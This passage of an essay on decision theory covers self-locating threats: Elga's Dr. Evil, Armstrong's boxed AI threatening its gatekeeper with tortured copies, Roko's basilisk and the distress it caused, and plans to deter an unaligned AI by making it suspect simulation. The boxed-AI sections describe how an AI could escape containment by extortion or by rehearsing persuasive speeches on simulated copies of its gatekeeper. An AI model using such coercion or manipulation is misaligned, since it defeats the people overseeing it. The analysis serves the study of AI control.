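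Whether to surrender depends on *H*, the harm of torture, and *C*, the cost of giving up the plan. A follower of CDT takes the other readers' choices as given. If he is a duplicate, surrendering saves him from *H* and costs him nothing, because he has no real battlestation to give up. If he is Dr. Evil, it costs him *C*. So he surrenders when

*N*/(*N* + 1) × *H* > 1/(*N* + 1) × *C*

or more simply when *N* × *H* > *C*. With one duplicate, he surrenders if torture would be worse for him than losing the plan. If losing the plan would be as bad as a hundred tortures, the Force needs 101 duplicates.

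A follower of EDT or FDT expects every reader to do what he does, so if he surrenders, the real Dr. Evil surrenders too. Suppose he wants the Earth destroyed even if he is stuck in a laboratory and will never see it. Then surrendering costs him *C* for certain, and refusing exposes him to *H* with probability *N*/(*N* + 1). He surrenders when

*N*/(*N* + 1) × *H* > *C*

and the left side never reaches *H*, however many duplicates the Force makes.

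| Duplicates | Credence in being one | CDT: surrender if losing the plan is less bad than | EDT or FDT: surrender if losing the plan is less bad than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 torture | 0.5 tortures |
| 9 | 9/10 | 9 tortures | 0.9 tortures |
| 99 | 99/100 | 99 tortures | 0.99 tortures |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 1,000,000 tortures | just under 1 torture |

With enough copies, a threatener can get anything out of a villain who follows causal decision theory (CDT), but it can get only as much out of the other villain as he would give up to avoid being tortured once.

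That second result depends on what a duplicate would care about. If the reader wants the Earth destroyed only if he is the one who does it, he loses something by surrendering only if he is the original, and the limit disappears. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises the same question about a player in Newcomb's problem who may be the predictor's simulation. The simulation will presumably stop existing soon after it chooses. A player who cares only about her own fate can therefore decide as if she were real, because if she isn't, her choice won't affect what happens to her. Dup can't ignore the possibility that he is a duplicate, because the Force will punish him if he doesn't surrender.

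If rationality requires Elga's principle, that counts against the three-band claim. A villain too dim to doubt that he is Dr. Evil launches his bomb, while a cleverer one realizes he may be Dup and surrenders. An even cleverer one can't reason his way back to safety, because *N*/(*N* + 1) is then the correct probability that he is a copy, and a better reasoner is more likely to reach it. His protection has to come from something else, such as his theory of choice, what he would care about as a copy, or a policy that discourages the threatener from copying him at all.

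Elga is uncomfortable with his conclusion that Dr. Evil should surrender. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling the battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state as his own and each set to be tortured if it surrendered. A reader of the message would then probably be one of those brains, and should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. If losing the plan is as bad as ten tortures and Dr. Evil has installed 300 brains, then by the CDT calculation the Force needs more than 310 duplicates to make him surrender. Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race". Greater intelligence would help in this race only by letting someone build brains faster.

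### Whether the even split is compulsory

The coma experiment has drawn most of the criticism. In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021), Azhar, Guth and Namjoo argue that Elga's reasoning about it is circular. Overnight, Al has stopped knowing who he is, but he has learned that his identity settles how the coin landed. If he would have been 90 percent confident of being Al in the second experiment, then his credence in heads should rise from 10 to 50 percent when he wakes in the coma experiment, because "heads and I am Al" and "tails and I am the duplicate" both started at 9 percent. It stays at 10 percent only if he began equally confident of being Al or the duplicate, which is what Elga was trying to prove. Their calculation shows that Al can begin with any credence in being Al without contradicting himself.

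Azhar and colleagues still think that the even split is reasonable for someone with no evidence either way, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. But they argue that rationality doesn't require the even split. Someone who insists on being 90 percent sure that he is Dr. Evil may be stubborn, but no one has shown that he is inconsistent.

Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues instead that Dr. Evil should not assign any precise probability. He borrows a distinction between risk and uncertainty from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk because she has good reason to give each slot a particular probability. Someone wondering whether a nuclear attack will hit an American city this century has no such reason, so she faces uncertainty. Weatherson thinks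 an indifference principle turns ignorance into a precise guide to action, and he proposes representing uncertainty with a range of probabilities instead. Dr. Evil could treat the two possibilities alike by giving each the range 0.2 to 0.8, or even 0 to 1.

Weatherson uses a horse race to illustrate what goes wrong in the coma experiment. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses, so she gives the die a 1 in 6 chance of having landed on two and has no precise probability for horse two winning. Then she hears Mack celebrating his win. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won, so her probability for the die becomes as vague as her probability for the horse. Al is in the same position when he wakes, because he knows the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. He has no reason to raise or lower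 his credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this gives him a reason to keep it at exactly 10 percent.

Using a range of probabilities that he is the copy would help Dr. Evil only if the range is wide. Suppose torture would be ten times as bad for him as losing the plan. By the CDT calculation, surrendering is better at any probability above 1 in 11, so he should surrender if his range is 0.2 to 0.8. If his range is 0 to 1, the calculation doesn't settle what he should do, and he needs some further rule. If that rule is to avoid the worst possible outcome, he would still surrender.

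Weatherson also shows that the principle can lead to conflicting probabilities when there might be infinitely many copies. In one of his stories, Dr. Evil rolls a die in front of Odysseus. If it lands on six, he will torture Odysseus. Otherwise he will release him for the time being, make two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, and tell them the same story. He will then roll again to decide whether to torture both duplicates or make two more from each, and so on until he rolls a six. Odysseus, who might be any of these people, looks at the die and puts his chance of torture at 1 in 6. But he can also count how many Odysseuses are tortured. If the first roll is a six, Dr. Evil tortures the only Odysseus there is. If the first six comes on the second roll, he tortures two out of three, and if it comes on the third, four out of seven. Whenever the process stops, more than half of all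 the Odysseuses have been tortured, so his chance seems to be above one half.

Defenders of indifference can escape the contradiction by rejecting the step from "more than half in every case" to "more than half". Weatherson thinks this step is more plausible than indifference itself. The two answers differ in how much a victim should pay to escape a threat. If Odysseus could buy his way out, he should be willing to pay up to a sixth of the harm on one calculation and at least half of it on the other.

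Weatherson also objects that Elga's principle is too easy to satisfy, because it compares only completely specific situations. Someone who has heard of a new element without learning its half-life has infinitely many such situations to consider, and gives each a credence of zero. She then satisfies the principle whatever she thinks about who she is, so Dr. Evil could escape the brain race just by hearing about such an element. Weatherson concludes that Elga needs a stronger version of the principle, which is the version he uses the infinite cases to argue against.

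Some philosophers would say that Dr. Evil needn't give in to the threat, because he has evidence that Dup lacks. On the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view, a person's evidence is whatever that person knows. The real Dr. Evil may know that he is on the moon, but Dup can't know this about himself, because it is false of him. Their evidence then differs even though they feel exactly alike. This would protect Dr. Evil however intelligent he was, but it is awkward to rely on, since Dup will claim the same protection.

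In *Against Self-Location* (2024), Emily Adlam goes further than any of these critics and denies that reason favours any particular answer. If you wake without a clock, some physical process determined when you woke, so your guess about the time can be better or worse. But no process assigned anyone to be Dr. Evil or Dup. The world contains two men in the same state, and once you have described them both, no physical fact remains for a credence to match. Adlam calls this pure self-locating uncertainty and thinks people go wrong by carrying over intuitions from ordinary cases like the clock.

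Adlam doesn't think betting settles the matter either. In a thought experiment about prisoners, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended one assignment of credences on the ground that 90 percent of the prisoners would win their bets if they followed it. Adlam thinks such credences just encode a practical goal, in this case that most of the prisoners win. The calculation for Dr. Evil fits this view rather well. A villain who was certain he was the original, but who was choosing for every reader at once and minded each duplicate's torture as much as his own, would also surrender when *N* × *H* > *C*. An observer couldn't tell from his surrender whether he was unsure who he was or cared about his duplicates.

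If Adlam is right, a capable agent could be certain that it is the original, and so refuse to be frightened by copies, without making any mistake in its reasoning. Every copy would be wrongly certain of the same thing, but a threatener that knew this would see no point in making copies, so the certainty would work as a policy of refusing threats.

Researchers have still not settled the question. They regularly use the principle in the foundations of physics. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) extends it to thought experiments that are not strictly about self-location, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) relies on it while admitting that the way it favors situations with many duplicates is somewhat unsettling. On the other side, *Realism about the external world* (2026) begins its case for idealism with someone who learns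 that a computer will simulate many slightly altered copies of her tonight. It argues that a complete physical description, which includes one of her now and many later, doesn't determine what she should expect to happen to her next. So equal credence is a respectable default, but the claim that every rational agent must adopt it is much harder to defend.

### The gatekeeper and the boxed AI

Stuart Armstrong's boxed AI makes the same kind of threat with software. In his own 2010 version, the AI tells its gatekeeper that if she doesn't let it out, it will create several million copies of her, and any copy that also refuses will suffer a thousand subjective years of torture. The future tense doesn't prove that she isn't a copy. She could reason that the AI is still waiting for her answer and so hasn't made the copies yet, but every copy would hear the same speech and could reason the same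 way.

On the self-location answer, she is almost certainly a copy and should act like one. A copy who opens a simulated box releases nothing, so opening it does harm only if she is the original. The CDT calculation is the same as Dr. Evil's, with *C* as the harm of releasing a hostile AI, which could be enormous. If she thinks losing humanity would be a billion times as bad as her own torture, several million copies aren't enough to persuade her to open the box. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation* describes a version in which the AI says it has already created a trillion simulated people, and promises endless euphoria to those who open the box and endless torment to those who don't. A trillion is more than enough to persuade her, even without counting the euphoria or the longer torment.

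Suppose a gatekeeper expects all her copies to choose as she does, and would still care about humanity if she were one of them. Then the number of copies doesn't affect her decision, and she keeps the box shut as long as releasing the AI would be worse than one person's torture. She can refuse without needing to deter anybody, even if she accepts that the copies exist, that she is almost certainly one of them, and that she is about to suffer terribly.

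The policy answer is that she should refuse, for the same reason as the FDT victim in Mechanical Blackmail. Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong that he would press reset every time, and that an AI good enough to simulate him would predict this and not make the threat. Vice likewise suggests that a policy of rigorously ignoring certain kinds of blackmail may be the only way to resist.

The two answers don't really contradict each other, because the self-location answer concerns what to do once the copies are running, and the policy answer concerns whether anyone will run them. Which one matters depends on facts about the AI.

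### Whether the copies exist, and who can check

If the AI will make the copies only after the real gatekeeper has refused, she can refuse and immediately switch it off. To carry out its threat, the AI would have to torture the copies before she reaches the switch, or escape some other way and do it later. It would also have no reason to, because torturing them by then couldn't change her answer. If the copies are already running, switching the AI off may not spare them, since a fast enough machine could simulate a thousand subjective years in the time she takes to decide.

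But the gatekeeper can't see inside the box, and the AI would like her to believe in the copies without having to run them. Elga removes this difficulty by stipulating that the Force never misleads anyone. Armstrong also asks readers to consider an AI that is trustworthy by design. Without such a stipulation, the gatekeeper has to decide how much to trust the AI. A second dispute about self-location may then matter more to her than the even split.

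This is the dispute about Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and make her forget the first waking before the second. The dispute is over how confident she should be of heads when she wakes. Elga says one third. He uses a principle of indifference to argue that the two tails wakings are equally likely, and a separate argument that the heads waking is as likely as the first tails waking. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* gives the same answer. Others say one half, because she knew that she would wake however the coin landed. Adlam prefers a version of that answer, since she thinks that evidence can determine how likely a world is but not how to divide its probability among the people in it.

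Suppose the gatekeeper, judging the AI as an outsider would, thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is running a million copies of her. If she reasons in the "one half" way, the chance that she is a copy is just under 1 percent, and it stays there however many copies the AI claims. If she reasons in the "one third" way, the odds that she is a copy are 1 percent of a million to one, or 10,000 to 1. With "one third" reasoning, the AI can make up for its poor credibility by claiming more copies, as long as her trust doesn't fall as fast as the number rises. Her trust probably should fall, since a trillion minds need far more computing power than a million. A gatekeeper who reasons in the "one half" way is safe from this trick without having to estimate the AI's computing power.

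The quality of the copies also matters. The AI has met the gatekeeper only through a text terminal, so it may have to invent most of her life. If it does, the indifference principle no longer applies, because her experience differs from the copies' experience, even if she doesn't know how. In Adlam's terms, her uncertainty is then the ordinary kind, so she can use ordinary evidence, such as whether her memories are too detailed for a machine to have made up from a few conversations. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a simulated gatekeeper might think her made-up memories looked detailed too. But Elga's argument assumes that Dr. Evil can trust his memories as a record of somebody's life. A gatekeeper who seriously suspects that the AI invented her memories has also lost much of her reason to believe in the laboratory, the box and the danger outside it.

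She could refuse to look at any proof the AI offers. If the AI can gain from its threat only by convincing her, she has no reason to help it do so. The AI could answer that it will carry out the threat whether or not she looks, and the outcome would then depend on which of them committed first.

### Copies as forecasts

An AI that can make a perfect copy of the gatekeeper can use the copy both as a hostage and to predict exactly what she will do. It can therefore find out whether the threat will work before it speaks to her.

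Nothing in Elga's story suggests that the Force checks whether Dr. Evil is likely to surrender before threatening him, and it has little reason to. The Earth is at stake, the threat requires only one duplicate, and if he refused, the Force would be no worse off than if it had stayed silent. His reputation for refusing would hardly deter it. The boxed AI has more to lose, because a gatekeeper who hears such a threat learns that the AI is hostile and may destroy it. The AI therefore has a strong motive to test whether the threat would work before making it.

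The inequality for Mechanical Blackmail can be extended to cover both. Here *e* and *a* are again the chances that the threatener targets someone who will refuse and someone who will give in, but targeting now means copying as well as threatening. For a person who, before any copying, cares about each copy's torture as much as her own, refusing is the better policy when

*e* × *N* × *H* < *a* × *C*

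If the threatener makes no forecast, *e* and *a* are equal, and she should refuse only when *N* × *H* < *C*, the same threshold as under CDT. If it makes a forecast, she can refuse even when it threatens many more copies. Suppose it threatens a trillion copies and she values humanity at a billion tortures. Refusing is then the better policy if the AI wrongly targets fewer than 1 refuser in 1,000.

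But making the forecast already creates copies. Suppose the AI tries its speech on copies first, and gives it to the real gatekeeper only if the copies open the box. Then a real gatekeeper who would refuse never hears the speech, so a refuser who does hear it can be sure that she is a copy. Her refusal protects the original by showing the AI that the threat doesn't work. Torturing her afterwards gains the AI nothing, because nobody outside will ever know, so an AI that is merely testing will probably just end the simulation. But an AI that has bound itself to carry out every threat, including those it makes in rehearsal, will torture her.

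Rehearsal also helps the AI without threats. It can simulate the gatekeeper a million times, try a different speech each time, and use whichever one persuades her to open the box. A policy of refusing blackmail won't protect her if that speech is a plausible argument or a sad story. To be safe, she would need to keep the box shut whatever the AI says, and her skill in judging arguments might make that harder.

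If the AI does carry out its threats in rehearsal, the copy faces a harsher version of Schwarz's choice about the $1 demand. She knows that she is a copy and that opening her simulated box would spare her a thousand years of torture. Under CDT, she should open it. If she does, the AI learns that the real gatekeeper will give in, so it makes the threat for real. She has a reason to refuse only if she cares what happens outside the simulation, and a very intelligent copy might not care.

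## Roko's basilisk and the people who took it seriously

The best-known acausal threat comes from an AI that nobody has built. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish people who had imagined it but not helped to create it. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing it would supposedly put people in danger.

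### How the argument works

Roko was writing about an AI that follows humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is Yudkowsky's term for a hypothetical procedure by which an AI would pursue human goals while allowing for moral progress. The extracts in LessWrong's article give an argument with five steps:

1. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, because its values are humanity's own and it could do a great deal of good.
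2. It could hasten its own creation if people in the past expected it to punish them for not helping.
3. It may therefore have bound itself to punish everyone who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them.
4. People who work this out give more, so the AI becomes more likely to arrive.
5. The AI targets people who have thought about this argument in particular, because they have a better chance of simulating its code. Reading about the threat therefore makes someone a target.

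Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way, and he did not want anyone to obey one. Rob Bensinger points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that other websites often described the argument as an appeal for donations, which is the opposite of what Roko meant. When a commenter told Roko that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks rather than more money, he replied that he was on the mob's side.

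In later versions, the AI punishes simulated copies of the people who failed to help, since many of them may be dead by the time it runs. A living reader may then wonder, as Dr. Evil does, whether she is already one of the copies. The dissenting LessWrong post also drops the requirement that the AI be benevolent, so the threat could come from almost any superintelligence with a goal that it can pursue only if it exists.

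Yudkowsky's point about bluffing can be written as an inequality. Suppose a reader helps with probability *q*₁ if the AI would punish her for refusing, and with probability *q*₀ if it is bluffing. With *G* for what the AI gains from her help and *K* for the expected cost of punishing, as before, being a real punisher is worthwhile only if

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *G* > *K*

Someone who has just read a frightening blog post might be 30 percent likely to help the AI. If her model of the AI is too crude to tell a punisher from a bluffer, she is 30 percent likely to help in either case, so the left side is zero. The AI then gets the full benefit of her fear without punishing anybody. It has a reason to punish people who don't help only if they can model it in enough detail to tell whether it would.

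This is why Yudkowsky told Roko, in a reply written largely in capital letters, not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him. He wrote that only such thinking could give them a motive to follow through. He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for about five years. In 2014 he explained that he had never believed Roko's version, but had feared that some unknown variant might work and had seen no benefit in spreading such ideas. He was also indignant that Roko had published something Roko himself believed would endanger readers.

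### Whether a finished AI would bother to punish

Roko's AI has the same problem as Bob, the program that runs only after Alice has paid or failed to pay. By the time either one runs, punishment just uses up resources, so an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) punishes nobody.

Yudkowsky called the wastefulness of carrying out the threat the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk, but he didn't think it was conclusive. Several alternatives to causal decision theory allow two agents to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that can keep its side of such a bargain when it would gain from betrayal might also carry out a threat when doing so is a waste. Yudkowsky accepted that most arguments against mutual betrayal also weaken this reason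 for dismissing the basilisk.

The resources needed to punish people may not deter such an AI. The dissenting post suggests that it could punish people in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the worlds where it exists. This would reduce the resources it expects to use, but it would reduce the reader's risk in the same proportion, so the AI would need a worse punishment to frighten her as much. It could use one if worse punishments took few extra resources. The reply is therefore decisive only against an AI that follows CDT. For any other AI, much depends on how its victims respond.

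### Whether acausal cooperation invites blackmail

In a 2014 *Slate* article, the journalist David Auerbach claimed that the danger came from timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT. He argued that if you are committed to that theory, thinking about the basilisk makes the blackmail more likely, because the AI will see that it works on you.

The argument for Roko's basilisk assumes that an agent who cooperates acausally will also obey acausal threats. But an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) takes one box in Newcomb's problem and still refuses to pay in Mechanical Blackmail. Bensinger argues more generally that if one agent can bind itself to carry out threats, another should be able to bind itself to ignore them.

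LessWrong's article admits that none of this is proved, and adds that if agents following timeless or updateless decision theory would give in, this would suggest that it isn't the right theory. That may be a sensible standard for designing a theory, but it wouldn't help an agent that already followed such a theory.

A critic in the comments on Bensinger's post objected that humans can't reliably bind themselves to anything. Bensinger replied that humans don't follow any decision theory consistently. They sometimes give in to ordinary blackmail and sometimes resist it, and they would presumably do the same with acausal blackmail. To show that the basilisk works on humans, Roko would have needed to show either that some norm of reasoning makes it irrational to refuse or that a known human weakness makes people give in. Bensinger thought Roko hadn't given a good argument for either.

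This is a fair answer to Roko, but it doesn't show that people are safe. A LessWrong commenter observed that understanding a decision theory, even very deeply, is different from implementing it. So learning timeless decision theory neither opens a reader to blackmail nor makes her reliably refuse it.

### What the two sides would need to know about each other

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023), a post meant to calm frightened readers, argues that vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't count as modelling it. To make a specific, conditional deal with the AI, a person would need to simulate it in enough detail to know what it would do in return. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying, and argues that someone with such a brain would probably also know how to trade with agents that don't practise extortion. On this account, agents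 become able to protect themselves at about the same level of ability at which they can first be threatened, which leaves hardly any middle band where they are vulnerable.

Bensinger illustrates the problem of bluffing with a blackmailer who makes five demands. Even if the victim meets only two, the blackmailer would rather not use resources to punish her, so something has to convince her that it will. A commenter objected that a superintelligence should be good at convincing people. Bensinger answered that it can deceive people once it exists, but until then only the victim's own crude idea of it could mislead her.

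The dissenting post argues that she doesn't need to model the whole AI. Most of a superintelligent mind has no bearing on whether it punishes her, and the part that does may be no more complicated than the argument for the basilisk, which humans can follow. A defender of this view compared the AI to a chess program. We can't predict the program's exact moves, but we can expect it to give up a pawn more readily than a queen.

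The comparison isn't very reassuring about the AI's motives. We know a chess program's goal because people build it to win and have watched it play, but nobody has watched a superintelligence decide whether to punish people for what they did before it existed. A reader can't know that the rest of its mind is irrelevant without knowing that nothing there, including its preference for bluffing, overrides the decision. The dissenting post considers an AI that works through the frightening argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the conclusion, and argues that if the AI can do this, the human must have been wrong to think the argument was sound. That is probably true, but the human can't find out whether she was wrong, so the AI still has no reason to punish her.

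### Other AIs with other demands

Another objection is that people could build many different AIs, and one of them might punish those who had helped a rival. Critics make a similar point about Pascal's wager, which holds that believing in God is worth the sacrifice because the possible reward is infinite. They reply that there might be a god who punishes belief.

Suppose a reader thinks that refusing to help brings punishment with probability *p*₁ and that helping brings equally bad punishment with probability *p*₂. She has a reason to help only if

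(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *H* > *C*

If an AI that punishes people for not helping is exactly as likely as one that punishes them for helping, the threats cancel. But if the punishment is a billion times worse than the burden of helping, the two probabilities have to match to within one part in a billion. So it isn't enough to say that some AI might make the opposite threat.

The dissenting post argues that they don't match. The AI it describes might appear on this planet within a few decades, which makes it a much narrower possibility than an arbitrary god. The post also argues that AIs with different goals would each like to exist in more worlds, so they could agree acausally on one policy towards humans instead of making competing demands. This is possible, but each AI wants people to build that particular AI, and someone who merely speeds up AI research may be helping its rivals.

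Competition could also remove the threat. A commenter on Bensinger's post imagined "Roko's Judge", which punishes people who don't support it, as the basilisk does, but also rewards those who do. A rational person would support the Judge instead. Another AI could then offer the same terms for a one-time payment of one cent, and a third could attract kind-hearted people by offering the reward without punishing anyone. A second commenter replied that AIs could outbid each other with promises they didn't intend to keep. But if people stop believing promises for that reason, they should stop believing threats too.

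Other agents may also deter the punisher. Bensinger notes that rational agents have a reason to discourage blackmail by punishing it. The dissenting post argues that if friendly superintelligences elsewhere would deprive a torturer of a millionth of its resources on average, torture is worthwhile only if it increases the share of worlds where the torturer exists by at least a millionth. The author finds such an increase very plausible but gives no way to estimate it.

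The threat might even backfire. Roko, the first person to publish it, responded by campaigning against the AI that would make it. People who fear such threats also don't all fear the same demand. In 2025 *The New York Times* quoted a blog by Ziz LaSota, who had come to believe that unfriendly AIs would torture her if she "persisted in trying to save the world", whereas Roko's AI would punish people for not trying hard enough.

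The many-AIs objection therefore leaves a reader unable to tell whether *p*₁ or *p*₂ is larger, though it doesn't prove that the threats cancel. If she obeys anyway, she is choosing for herself which demand to obey.

### A version with no bargain

Most of these replies assume that the AI wants something from its victim. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a question posted on LessWrong, drops that assumption. In its scenario, someone asks herself whether to do everything she can to create an observer who will ask the same question and suffer horribly if the answer is no. If she answers no, she may turn out to be such an observer, created by somebody who answered yes.

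The post compares two hypotheses. In the first, the world is as it appears, and about one in ten thousand of its 7 billion people have asked themselves the question. In the second, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated observers who are all asking it. The post uses Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were picked at random from all observers. A random observer has a 0.0001 chance of asking the question under the first hypothesis and a chance close to 1 under the second. Someone who asks it should therefore multiply the odds of the second hypothesis relative to the first by about 10,000.

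This is less alarming than it sounds, because the result also depends on how likely she thought the second hypothesis was to begin with. If she gave it one chance in a million, it rises to about 1 percent, and if she gave it one in a billion, to about one in 100,000. Adding more simulations can't make the factor much larger than 10,000, because the share of observers asking the question can't exceed 1.

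Elga's version of the indifference principle doesn't support this step either, because it compares people within one world and these hypotheses describe different worlds. The post's author also had doubts, because the same reasoning would favour any hypothesis on which most observers are thinking your present thoughts, and it might lead to solipsism, the view that nobody else exists. She later added that each hypothesis contains exactly one observer who is *her*, so asking the question may give her no evidence about which is true.

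One commenter recommended ignoring acausal blackmail, just as one ignores ordinary blackmail. The author replied that an agent who thinks she may be a simulation has a causal reason to answer yes, since that could spare her the punishment. This is correct if she follows CDT, but if she follows FDT, she also considers where the simulations came from. They exist only because earlier observers answered yes, so if everyone who reasons as she does answers no, none of them creates any. Refusal protects her by breaking a chain in which each punisher acts from fear of being punished, whereas in Mechanical Blackmail it works by leaving the blackmailer with nothing to gain. Refusal fails here if the people who built the simulations reason differently from her.

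### Which band humans are in

Raemon and Yudkowsky put humans in the weak band. The dissenting post puts them in the middle, where they can understand a threat but can't take part in whatever arrangements protect more capable minds from it. The post says that if the basilisk exists, either beings become immune above some level of complexity, or even extremely intelligent beings are limited in how well they can cooperate.

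Part of Raemon's reassurance makes the weak band look less secure. Raemon quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who argues that distant agents would reach agreement through short proofs about each other because full simulations take much more computation. If short proofs are enough, a planet-sized brain may not be necessary. A distressed reader noticed this and commented that the idea had made the subject "a bit more scary". Raemon says the question isn't settled.

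Distinguishing fear from danger makes the disagreement easier to resolve. Some humans can clearly model a threatener well enough to be frightened, as a middling reasoner can. But no one has shown that a human can tell a threatener who would punish from one who is bluffing, so a superintelligence has no more reason to punish a frightened human than a human who has never heard of it. A frightened person can therefore still have the protection of a weak reasoner.

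That protection depends on humans being bad at predicting AIs. Another commenter on Raemon's post agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was worried because the argument will no longer apply once advanced AI exists. AIs may know enough about each other to make threats credible.

The dissenting post nevertheless concludes that a rational person who has already thought deeply about the basilisk would help speed up AI. It says that even a 0.1 percent chance would be too much to ignore, because nothing else matters to someone being tortured badly enough. But the same reasoning would make a rational person obey anyone who described a bad enough torture, including someone who demanded slower AI development. LessWrong users gave the post a score of −8.

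### Reports of distress

Roko wrote in 2010 that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute had been worried enough to have terrible nightmares. Later accounts of a wider panic relied mostly on Yudkowsky's reaction. Auerbach described LessWrong users as "freaked out", but Bensinger replied that commenters had promptly rejected Roko's argument and that the ban had kept them from saying so. According to LessWrong's article, no source reporting a panic had cited evidence beyond the moderation.

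Some commenters thought this defence went too far. They agreed that hardly anyone accepted Roko's argument as stated, but said that many users found something like it plausible, and that Yudkowsky wouldn't have banned the subject for years if he had thought it absurd. One guessed that he gave about a 10 percent chance to some version of the basilisk being viable. Bensinger said he would be greatly surprised if Yudkowsky gave even 5 percent to a quick fix that made the argument work on humans. Both could be right, because a viable version of the basilisk might need more than a quick fix or might not work on humans.

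The best figures come from a survey six years later. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) reports that 3,083 people took part. Of the 1,469 who answered whether Roko's argument was correct, 75 said yes, including 8 who also said they didn't know what it was. Another 339 thought it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. About a fifth of respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, if only for a moment. Only 93 out of 1,518 had worried about it for a day or more, and 13 for a month or more. The survey missed anyone who had been upset enough to leave the community.

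The survey also gives a rough idea of how many people complied. Those who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to Yudkowsky's institute. Together they gave about $6,600, roughly 5 percent of the total, which matches their share of the responses. Among people who had worried about the basilisk, the most common donation was $10, while Roko's AI demanded all of their disposable income.

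Raemon reported in 2023 that about once a month a new user came to LessWrong worried about the basilisk or something like it. Others would explain why the threat doesn't work, and the new user would ask about some special case they hadn't covered. Raemon thinks many of these people are caught in a loop of anxiety that further analysis prolongs, and recommends sleep, exercise, friends or a therapist instead. Raemon admits that this is guesswork, having never seen anyone go from being very worried to not being worried. One reader, who had been worrying for about ten months, replied that recent attempts to face the fear by reading more about it had left them feeling stuck and afraid that they had already thought in too much detail.

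Raemon also knows about a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously without being troubled by it. Nobody measured their intelligence or that of the frightened newcomers, so the contrast doesn't establish the three-band claim, which puts the newcomers in the middle and the calm experts above them. The calm people may have stayed with the subject because it never upset them. And people who can't follow the argument, or who dismiss it at once, have no reason to write to the moderators.

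Temperament could explain the pattern just as well. The survey analysis found that autism made basilisk anxiety somewhat more likely, while anxiety disorders and especially obsessive-compulsive disorder raised the likelihood much more. It didn't compare the worried respondents with the others on any measure of intelligence.

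## Simulations meant to make a new AI spare humanity

Several writers have tried to reverse the basilisk, in which a powerful AI puts pressure on people, so that people put pressure on the AI instead. They worry that an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might seize control of the Earth and put the matter and sunlight that keep humans alive to other uses. They want to give the AI reason to suspect that this Earth is a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation cares how the AI treats the humans inside.

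### From deterrence to a deal

Rolf Nelson proposed a version of this in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined that in one possible 2040, people build a friendly AI and all is well. In another, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the planet into computing hardware. Nelson wanted the friendly AI to simulate such rogue AIs and treat them according to how they treated their simulated humans. A real rogue AI would then have to consider that it might be simulated too.

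He thought this had a low but non-zero probability of working, and described it as a possible last line of defence. The first problem he listed was that the AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. He had also read Elga's paper on Dr. Evil, and suspected that Elga would not really surrender.

A later post on LessWrong objected that the rogue AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it first looked at the outside world. Anyone who simulated it would then find that it had committed itself first. Other readers described the plan instead as cooperation, in which friendly and rogue AIs simulate one another and each does something the other wants.

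Nick Bostrom briefly mentioned the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation might do what it expects the simulators to reward, even if there are no simulators. *Message to Any Future AI* tries to bring this about by telling the AI directly that it is probably inside a testing simulation with an unknown number of levels. It uses Nelson's argument to support the claim that the simulation tests whether the AI is benevolent towards humans.

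David Matolcsi posted the most detailed proposal on LessWrong in September 2024. He didn't claim its parts were new, but he was frustrated that nobody had written up the strongest version.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi's plan relies on a future civilization that has built a superintelligent AI with the right goals and spread through much of the universe. It would use a small fraction of its resources to simulate societies like ours that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over the world and hasn't yet built smarter successors. If software simulations couldn't fool it, the civilization could let life evolve on real planets under a fake sky.

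Once an unaligned AI has taken over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To earn the reward, it must do the following:

1. It stops anyone from building another dangerous AI, and otherwise leaves the humans unharmed.
2. It rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
3. It does this before it becomes much more intelligent, and before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation.

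The simulators then reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in their own universe. An AI that harms the humans or starts running tests instead gets, at best, a server to run on.

After rewriting itself, the AI is free to conquer everything except the Earth. As it expands, it will become more confident that it is in base reality, the world that is not a simulation, because simulators probably wouldn't create so much space. But by then it has already bound itself to leave the humans alone.

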